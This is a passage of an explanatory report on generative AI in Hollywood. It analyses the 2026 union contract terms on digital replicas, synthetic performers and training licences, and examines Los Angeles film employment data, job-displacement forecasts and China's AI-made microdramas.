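The change to the word "scripted" means that if producers rewrite a farewell scene in June after an actor filmed it in March, they can no longer argue that the June lines were "scripted" and have a replica speak them without the actor's consent. David Fincher's practice of combining the picture from one take with the sound from another probably still needs no new consent under this rule, because the actor performed both.

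The dubbing rule will take longer to have an effect. If a film starts shooting in June 2027, its producer can dub it with replicas in 2029 without asking the cast.

Producers must also restrict access to replicas and protect them from copying. They may use audition recordings only for casting, a limit that, as worded, also rules out using self-taped auditions as training data.

### A background actor scanned for one day

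A producer that wants a full body scan of a background actor hired for one day on a crowd scene must now have an "articulable business reason", though it does not have to volunteer it. The producer also needs the actor's consent. Under rules carried over from 2023, it normally has to give 48 hours' notice, describe the intended use and count scanning time as paid work. It cannot use digital extras to meet the contract's minimum number of live extras.

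Requiring consent gives less protection to an extra who needs the day's pay than to a star, because the production can probably find another extra who will agree. But a producer can't avoid the requirement by building a replica from the day's footage instead of a scan, since both kinds of replica now have the same protection.

A producer that wants to use the replica in a different film has to ask the actor again and pay for the use. If the replica plays a speaking character, the actor should receive a principal performer's rate for the days the part would have taken. The minimum for a day performer is about $1,280 under the 2026 rates, so a three-day part would pay about $3,840.

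If the producer breaks these rules, the union can take the claim to arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears it instead of a court. The actor then does not have to pay for a lawsuit over a few thousand dollars. But someone has to notice the breach first, and a digital extra in a stadium crowd is hard to recognise, even for the actor who was scanned to create it.

### What became of the "Tilly tax"

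SAG-AFTRA went into the 2026 talks hoping to remove the financial reason for using synthetic performers. Under its proposed "Tilly tax", named after the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood, a producer would have paid into a compensation fund what a union member would have earned in the role, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. A synthetic performer would then have cost as much as a real actor. "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans," the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said in March, as quoted by Swezey.

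The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap that such a payment was a "nonstarter" because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. This is a weak objection to the fee, since a studio that used no synthetic performers would have paid nothing. It would be a reasonable objection to a detailed set of rules.

In the film and television contract, producers state that they do not intend to use a "Synthetic" in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule, a process Crabtree-Ireland expects to take about a month. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned.

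The tax does exist for commercials, where TheWrap refers to it as a "Tilly Tax". In 2025 SAG-AFTRA announced a commercials contract with provisions that "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers". The union needs the tax most in advertising because advertisers already use AI performers.

### A synthetic performer in a speaking part

Suppose a studio wants an AI-generated hotel receptionist, with a generated voice, in scenes that would take an actor three days to film. The receptionist counts as a Synthetic if all of these are true:

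- the studio has hired no human performer for the role;
- the character is meant to look like a real human performer and clearly does;
- viewers cannot recognise it as any particular performer;
- no human supplies the voice.

The studio then has to notify the union and explain what the receptionist adds. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to. A lower cost probably isn't enough, because the value has to be to the film. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that producers usually cite stunts too dangerous or physically impossible for a human, or characters who are themselves artificial. Even then, the studio has to show that a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid, could not do the job as well. It almost certainly could not show this for a receptionist who answers the telephone.

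Nobody automatically receives any money. The union might ask for a payment in exchange for its agreement, or win damages if the studio goes ahead in breach of the contract. The published terms set no amount, and they describe damages as the remedy, not an order to remove the character from the film.

This would deter a studio as well as the tax would have only if the damages, which can exceed the lost pay, are large enough. The tax would have cost $3,840 every time, exactly cancelling the saving, but a studio pays damages only if it loses. If it sees a one-in-four chance of losing, the award would have to exceed $15,360, four times the actor's pay, before the average cost exceeded the saving.

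Legal fees and a month's delay would probably cancel out the saving on a receptionist's role, but the saving on a leading role could be millions of dollars, and a studio might accept the risk. The new procedure may also cost a studio less than the tax if the studio can prove significant additional value, because the tax would have applied whatever the studio's reason.

The definition also leaves a loophole. If the studio hires a human to record the receptionist's lines, the character no longer counts as a Synthetic. The studio pays the voice actor but no longer needs an actor to play the receptionist on screen.

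### Licensing old films and scripts for training

Actors and writers won almost the same new right over AI training. A studio that licenses their work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the union in writing and, if asked, discuss the licence and any payment. The WGA's clause covers scripts and the films and series based on them. The writers' contract also keeps all its 2023 protections, including those on credit and disclosure.

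When a studio licenses its catalogue, the contracts entitle actors and writers to written notice and a meeting, but neither union can veto the licence and neither is guaranteed any of the fee. By contrast, the 2025 commercials contract forbids using performers' data for AI training without their consent.

The actors' clause also applies only when a studio receives payment from an unaffiliated company for performances that will train a publicly available commercial model. A training licence of the kind Google was reportedly discussing with the studios would qualify. Lionsgate's planned custom model probably would not have, because only Lionsgate could use it. Netflix can let its subsidiary InterPositive train AI on a production's footage without triggering the clause.

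Before the talks, the writers had wanted more, namely payment when AI companies use work that the guild's contract protects, according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. The studios' negotiators answered by pointing to the collapse of Disney's agreement with OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*. Their argument was reasonable in April, when there was little licence income to share. But Disney's agreement was a licence for characters, so its collapse was weak evidence that nobody would pay for training data. By September, Google was reportedly negotiating to do so, but the writers cannot strike for a better clause until 2030.

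### Directors, animation and crew

The directors' agreement renews a 2023 promise that a person will continue to do directors' work. It also gives directors control over AI-generated footage and sets up an employer-funded training programme, according to DGA (2026). This control protects directors differently from the consent and pay that actors won. It should help a director who objects to generated shots that a studio wants to add, but not an actor who objects to a shot that the director wants.

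Actors who voice cartoons work under separate contracts. The film and television rule on synthetic performers would not help them much, because cartoon characters rarely look like real human performers. In October, union members ratified new four-year agreements for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). The agreements expand AI protections (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*).

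Most film crews were not part of the 2026 negotiations. Their union, IATSE, signed a contract in 2024 that runs until July 2027. Under it, an employer cannot require workers to write AI prompts in a way that displaces another covered worker. An effects artist or editor has no equivalent of a digital replica to license, so crew contracts deal with who does the work rather than with consent.

### The arguments over the deals

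The union argues that it could not have obtained a ban and that uncertainty will discourage studios almost as well. Crabtree-Ireland told AFP that the rule on synthetic performers was "a very strong disincentive", though not quite a complete prohibition (France 24, *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*, 2026). He has also argued that bargaining regulates AI faster than legislation does. The slow progress of the NO FAKES Act, which he wants Congress to pass, supports that argument.

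John August, a member of the Writers Guild's negotiating committee, said before the talks that the 2023 protections had "held up" and that studios were not using members' scripts to generate replacements, according to The A.V. Club. He was defending a contract the guild had negotiated, but the guild also had good reason to publicise any breach it found.

The main attraction for the studios was four years without a strike. The 2023 strikes had cost them billions of dollars, according to France 24. The studios also remained free to experiment with AI, whose uses they could not yet predict. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the agreement lets the two sides discuss real projects as they arise and could lead to more concrete rules in the next contract.

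Some actors objected to committing the union to a four-year deal while AI changes so quickly, according to Media City Groove. They have a good case, since Sora 2 was launched and discontinued within seven months, and the best video models of 2030 will probably do things that none of the negotiators had seen in April. The broad wording on synthetic performers should stay useful longer than a list of banned techniques would, but the union can't reopen the training clause simply because the market for licences has grown.

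The harshest criticism came from the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which campaigns against the unions' leaders. It argued that writers had no individual right to refuse AI training on their work and that studios could still use AI for outlines and concepts. Both points are largely correct. The 2023 rules protect the credit and pay of writers who are hired, but they don't stop studios from developing ideas with AI and hiring fewer writers. The site overstated the guild's power when it described training licences as "union-approved", because the guild's summary mentions only notice and discussion.

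The site's June article, *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026), called the deals a "coordinated betrayal". That description fits poorly with the new rules on replicas, several of which give actors consent rights or pay they did not have before. It is a fairer description of the terms on AI training, where the unions won little.

### Whom the contracts do not bind

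A collective agreement binds the companies that sign it or authorise someone to sign for them. The writers' contract, for instance, is between the guild and the AMPTP, which acts for companies listed in an appendix (WGA, 2026). Training their models on union members' work does not make OpenAI, ByteDance or Midjourney parties to these agreements. If one of them copies a film without a licence from the studio, the clause on training licences doesn't apply. The studio can sue for copyright infringement, but its contract with the actors does not entitle them to a share of any damages.

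Independent producers can also sign with SAG-AFTRA. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* gives a minimum of $257 a day for the smallest productions. Producers have a strong reason to sign, because the union forbids its members to work for those who have not. A company that generates its whole cast, including the voices, does not need union members, so it has no such reason to sign and can ignore the rule on synthetic performers. The rule therefore binds mainly the companies that still employ actors.

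The microdramas described earlier are another gap. If a major studio starts making them on more than an experimental basis, SAG-AFTRA can ask to negotiate terms. If the talks fail, the contract lets the union publish recommendations for actors who negotiate on their own. For now, a studio that makes a microdrama can negotiate rates under the looser rules for online productions. The agreement doesn't cover the Chinese companies that release most microdramas.

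The unions also lobby governments, because laws can apply to companies that never hire union members. In November, the Writers Guild of America West (WGAW) responded to a European Union consultation on copyright and generative AI, according to its *Know Your Rights*.

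## What has happened to film and television jobs

Union contracts protect the people studios hire, and studios have been hiring fewer of them. Los Angeles County's film and television industry averaged 92,454 private payroll jobs in 2025, 36.3 percent below its 2022 peak, according to a county report covered in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). That implies a peak of about 145,000 jobs and a loss of about 53,000. Most of the decline has causes other than AI. AI video models improved greatly over the same years, but the decline began before they could replace much of anyone's work.

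### Jobs and shooting days

The fall in employment is smaller when measured from 2019 than from the 2022 peak. Employment in 2025 was 21.3 percent below its 2019 level, which implies about 117,000 jobs in 2019. The industry therefore added about 28,000 jobs between 2019 and 2022, then lost all of those and another 25,000 by 2025.

The US film and sound recording industries lost 3,600 jobs in June 2026, according to *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026). Employment in movies and music rose in November, even though total US employment fell slightly, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs* (2026). Two months of data are too few to establish a trend, and the data for both months combine film with music.

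FilmLA, the nonprofit that coordinates film permits in the Los Angeles area, provides a longer local data series, measured in shoot days. A shoot day is one crew's permission to film at one or more locations within a 24-hour period.

| Period | Shoot days | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 36,792 | |
| 2023 | 24,873 | −32.4% |
| 2024 | 23,480 | −5.6% |
| 2025 | 19,694 | −16.1% |
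| January to September 2026 | 14,003 | −7.1% |

The first two totals come from Los Angeles Business Journal's *FilmLA*, and the next two from FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*. The 2026 figure is the sum of the totals for three quarters, which come from SHOOT's *Encouraging Signs For L.A. Area Filming* (2026), FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026) and *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026).

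Shoot days are an imperfect measure of work. They leave out filming on studio stages, and a crew of three making an online video counts the same as a crew of 150 making a drama. If small shoots replace large ones, employment can fall while the number of shoot days stays level.

### Why there is less work

Los Angeles lost about 17,100 annual shoot days between 2022 and 2025, and 70 percent of that loss came in 2023. OpenAI first showed Sora to the public in February 2024, so AI video cannot explain most of the fall.

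The strikes explain much of the decline in 2023. Writers were on strike until 27 September and actors until 9 November, which left little time to restart production that year. But Variety reported that commercials and reality television also declined, although neither strike directly affected them. The total was even lower in 2024, when no writers' or actors' strike stopped filming.

Streaming companies also cut US production, from 539 series in 2022, when they were spending heavily to win subscribers, to 414 in 2025. That was still more than the 260 they made in 2019. Los Angeles County's share of those series fell from 34.6 percent in 2019 to 23.6 percent in 2025, so the number made there rose only slightly, from about 90 to about 98, but theatrical film production had fallen by 52 percent.

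The county report attributes more than three quarters of the drop in film production to lost market share, meaning producers made the films elsewhere. Subsidies, unlike AI, give producers an obvious reason to choose London over Los Angeles. In 2024, 120 jurisdictions worldwide offered film and television incentives, 39.5 percent more than seven years earlier, according to figures cited by the California State Assembly.

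Los Angeles County's share of US film and television jobs fell from 35 to 27 percent during 2023, but researchers at Otis College found that the work had not moved to any one competing city, according to LAist. Luminate (2026), an entertainment data company, reports that many other production centres are struggling too. Moving production abroad therefore explains more of the decline in Los Angeles than of the decline in film work generally.

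California's larger tax credit is a partial test of how much subsidies matter. In the third quarter of 2026, subsidised film and television projects accounted for 505 shoot days, up from 242 a year earlier. The CBS drama *Tracker* moved to Los Angeles from British Columbia because of the credit, according to its showrunner. But unsubsidised drama fell from 433 shoot days to 250, so some of the gain may have come from shows that would have filmed in Los Angeles anyway and now receive the credit. Fuster (2026) also reports in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* that production spending was falling internationally.

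Mergers threaten a different group of workers. Paramount Skydance's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery could put about 4,500 film and television jobs in the county at risk over three years, almost 5 percent of the 2025 total, according to *4,500 LA Film, TV Jobs at Risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (2026). An earlier version of the estimate put about 2,500 jobs at risk, many in areas such as corporate and technology work. Merged companies often remove duplicate departments, and a studio that does this may credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

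AI may still have contributed to the smaller declines since 2024. Studios might also have postponed projects because they expected production to become cheaper, which would reduce work before AI replaced anyone. Executives interviewed for McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* said AI output was not yet good enough to cause much disruption. Today's models have probably made that judgement out of date, but it helps explain why AI had little effect on earlier employment figures.

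### The forecast of 204,000 affected jobs

*Future Unscripted* (2024), the best-known estimate of AI's effect on Hollywood, forecast that AI would disrupt about 203,800 US entertainment jobs by 2026. The Animation Guild and three other organisations that represent or support artists commissioned it from CVL Economics, a consulting firm that also worked on the county's 2026 reports about lost production and the merger.

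CVL Economics surveyed 300 people between 17 November and 22 December 2023. They were 96 top executives, 100 other senior executives and 104 middle managers in six industries, including music, games and publishing. Only 120 worked in film, television and animation, and the firm added 30 from broadcasting when it analysed that sector.

The survey asked respondents whether AI would lead their divisions to merge job titles, replace them or do neither over the next three years, and what percentage of jobs would be affected. CVL Economics turned the answers into a "displacement score" for each industry and for selected occupations. It then combined the scores with official employment figures, task descriptions for each occupation and data from job advertisements.

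CVL Economics forecast that AI would disrupt 118,500 of 555,000 film, television and animation jobs, or 21.4 percent. It counted a job as disrupted if AI affected enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. If a studio merged two jobs into one, both could count as disrupted even though only one person left. CVL Economics wrote that its overall total of 204,000 disrupted jobs did not necessarily mean that many job losses, but elsewhere in the report it called the jobs "displaced", which made the forecast easy to misread.

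The forecast's total could also be too low, because it excluded freelancers and gig workers. About 29 percent of workers in arts, design, entertainment and media are self-employed or have similar arrangements, compared with about 7 percent across major occupational groups. Companies can stop hiring freelancers without announcing layoffs. On the other hand, the forecast did not include an estimate of how many new jobs AI might create.

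Some of the survey's answers are hard to reconcile. Three quarters of respondents said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, yet only a quarter said their company had an AI programme in place. Fewer respondents, almost two thirds, expected AI to consolidate or replace job titles over the following three years. Some may have counted informal use of ChatGPT or small changes to people's duties. The answers are a poor basis for estimating precisely how many jobs are affected.

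CVL Economics expected AI to disrupt 39,500 film and television jobs across California within three years. That period is almost over, but official statistics cannot confirm the forecast because they do not count disrupted jobs. A fall in total employment would not confirm it either, since jobs can be lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Los Angeles County alone lost about 53,000 film and television jobs between 2022 and 2025, but the county attributes most of the decline in film production to competition from other places.

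The executives underestimated the technology. Only 44 percent thought AI would produce convincing foreign-language dubbing within three years, and 35 percent expected to use it for realistic synthetic actors. Current models can generate people who speak, move and show emotion, at least for short scenes. Employment has changed more slowly than the models, partly because a producer also needs consent, insurance and a distributor willing to accept the footage.

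### Evidence by occupation

Total employment figures cannot distinguish the effect of AI from that of a general shortage of productions. A better study would compare workers whose tasks AI can do with similar workers whose tasks it cannot, before and after AI tools became available.

**Visual effects.** The closest study, *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), covers freelance work outside Hollywood. It examined job advertisements on a large online freelancing platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After image generators appeared, advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17 percent relative to those for work that was harder to automate. Because both groups faced the same economy, AI is a plausible cause of the difference. But most of the clients were not film studios, and a small business can use a generated logo more easily than an effects supervisor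 can use an unstable shot.

The comparison group of harder-to-automate work included video and audio services. A similar study today would need a different group, because AI can now generate video and audio.

Not all large job losses in visual effects have involved AI. Technicolor, which owned the effects companies MPC and The Mill, collapsed in February 2025 after failing to find new investors. Its management blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, an expensive corporate separation and a shortage of orders after the writers' strike.

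In February 2024, the film-maker Tyler Perry told The Hollywood Reporter that he had stopped an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio after seeing what the AI video generator Sora could do. Perry had not yet built the new soundstages, so nobody lost an existing job there, but construction workers and future crews lost possible work, which layoff figures don't count.

About 15 percent of the film and television leaders in the CVL Economics survey thought storyboard artists' jobs were at risk, while about a third thought so of sound editors and 3D modellers. They may have underestimated the risk to storyboard artists. A storyboard does not appear in the finished film, so small visual faults matter less and the studio has fewer legal checks to do. A director can replace a week of an artist's work with generated pictures without anybody recording a job loss. Artists who still get work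 may be given those pictures as a starting point and have fewer days to improve them.

AI threatens several dubbing jobs because one system can translate a line, imitate a voice and redraw the actor's mouth. A 2024 study for CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, forecast that people who translate and adapt scripts for dubbing and subtitles could have 56 percent of their revenue at risk by 2028. Those losses may not happen, because viewers can reject AI dubs, as they did with the anime dubs that Amazon withdrew. The threat to voice actors is greatest when a distributor cancels a recording it would otherwise have paid for.

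**Editing.** Guzman-Lopez (2026) reported in *Hollywood editors are hurting. Can a new tax credit change things?* that editors were short of work in September 2026. A bill then awaiting the governor's signature offered some hope to editors, sound designers and other post-production workers. Fewer shoots lead to fewer editing jobs a few months later, even if no editor uses AI. The new tools can also add work, as when they gave David Fincher's editors many more combinations of picture and sound to consider. A useful measure would be the number of paid editing weeks on similar productions before and after they adopted AI.

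Work for extras depends heavily on the number of shoots, so the decline in shoots since 2022 would have reduced it even without digital replicas. Effects companies had also been filling stadiums and battlefields with digital crowds for decades before AI-generated video. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to know how many extras productions hire per shooting day for comparable scenes. The union's rules on consent and minimum numbers of live extras should slow replacement on the productions they cover.

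Any effect of AI on jobs should appear early in commercials, because they are short and advertisers already use AI performers. Los Angeles had 562 commercial shoot days in the third quarter of 2026, 15.9 percent fewer than a year before. Shoot days for feature films rose 2.1 percent, but the comparison is unfair because California gives tax credits to films and not to commercials.

Reality television is a better comparison for commercials, because viewers expect real people and most reality programmes have not received the tax credit. In the last quarter of 2025 and the second and third quarters of 2026 combined, shoot days fell from a year earlier by about 20 percent for commercials and about 21 percent for reality television. AI may have replaced some commercial shoots, but commercial shoot days fell no faster than those for a type of programme that AI can't easily replace. Reality television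 has problems of its own, so this does not rule out an effect on advertising.

An AI-made advertisement can also employ many people without adding a shoot day. About 100 people worked on Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas commercial, including a small team that generated more than 70,000 clips, according to the Wall Street Journal. Earlier commercials employed a similar number, but this one had no camera operators, drivers or caterers on location.

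Worker surveys and interviews do little to separate these effects. In a 2024 HarrisX survey, 55 percent of entertainment workers expected AI to have a major impact on animators within two years, and 50 percent expected visual-effects artists to be heavily affected, according to Cartoon Brew. They made these predictions when many people were already short of work. *President Trump says 'Hollywood is dead.'* (Bushman, 2026) quotes interviews with Los Angeles workers who used phrases such as "a dying industry", which describes their situation but does not identify its cause.

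CVL Economics expected the greatest losses in entry-level jobs, where future supervisors learn the work and meet the people who later hire them. A studio that stops recruiting assistants today might not notice a shortage of experienced artists until the 2030s.

### China's short dramas

In China, AI has replaced actors and crews on a much larger scale. It generated more than 95 percent of the microdramas released there in early 2026, but that share does not measure how much work people have lost.

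The other 5 percent could still amount to about 6,000 filmed series in the first quarter. If companies had also filmed 6,000 in the same quarter of 2025, all the AI series would have been additional and crews would have had as much work as before. If they had filmed 12,000, filming would have fallen by half. Counting filmed series, or the days actors worked, would therefore be more useful than AI's share of releases.

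Work on AI series may partly replace the hours lost on filmed ones. Suppose a filmed microdrama employs 40 people for a week, or 280 days of paid work. A $3,000 budget for an AI series would cover at most 60 days at $50 a day, and fewer after paying for computing time. Companies would have to make nearly five AI series to replace the work lost from each filmed one they dropped. China's output has grown enough to make this possible.

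But those hours mostly go to different people from the ones who lost work. A make-up artist or a driver cannot easily switch to writing prompts and choosing clips. Actors might sell their likenesses or record voices, but a producer who generates both does not need actors.

The new jobs can also disappear quickly. If the share of attempts that produce a usable shot rises from about 20 percent to the 90 percent possible with Seedance 2.0, 100 usable shots take about 111 attempts instead of 500. A team of nine people generating shots could in principle shrink to two, unless the company made several times as many series.

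Short vertical series, or microdramas, are one of the few kinds of filming that are growing in Los Angeles. Online content, which includes them, rose by 16.3 percent to 556 shoot days in the third quarter of 2026, almost as many as commercials. The county's report recommends training more people to work on microdramas. That could help crews find work now, but in China, AI-made microdramas have already taken over most of the share of releases that filmed ones once held, and American crews cost more. Union rules and viewers' attachment to real actors may slow the same change in the United States, at least on union productions.

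### Does cheaper production create more work?

Film-makers who welcome AI often argue that lower costs will lead to more films. A studio might approve a science-fiction series it would once have rejected as too expensive, then hire writers, actors and editors to make it. The same can happen with individual scenes. Artists got work on the building collapse in *El Eternauta*, which the production could not have afforded without AI.

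If AI reduces the labour needed for each series by a share s, the number of series has to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to keep the total amount of work the same. With a 20 percent saving, the number of US streaming series would have to rise from 414 in 2025 to about 518, which is close to the 2022 peak. With a 50 percent saving, it would have to rise to 828, far more than streaming companies have ever ordered.

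The boom before 2022 supports part of the argument, since Los Angeles added about 28,000 jobs while streaming companies doubled their output. But those companies hired more people because they were spending more, not because production had become cheaper. A company that saves money with AI can also keep it as profit, pay more for sports rights or reduce its debts. Viewers also have limited time, so the thousandth new series is worth much less to a streaming service than the hundredth.

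Los Angeles County's share of US wide-release films with budgets under $20 million rose from 8.3 percent in 2019 to 2021 to 12.3 percent in 2022 to 2025, while its share fell in every higher budget category. The number of low-budget films made there may not have risen, and much of the change came before AI video was useful. Still, the increase suggests that crews can find work on cheaper films, perhaps at lower pay.

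In the CVL Economics survey, 94 percent of executives expected AI to create new roles or job titles. But a studio could create a new title while cutting jobs, for example by renaming its storyboard artist an "AI visualisation artist" and letting an assistant go. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a better example of new work, because its small crew spent a year on a film that might not otherwise exist. *Sanxingdui* employed more people, but it earned back only a small part of its cost. Investors will keep paying for jobs like these only if more of the films attract an audience.
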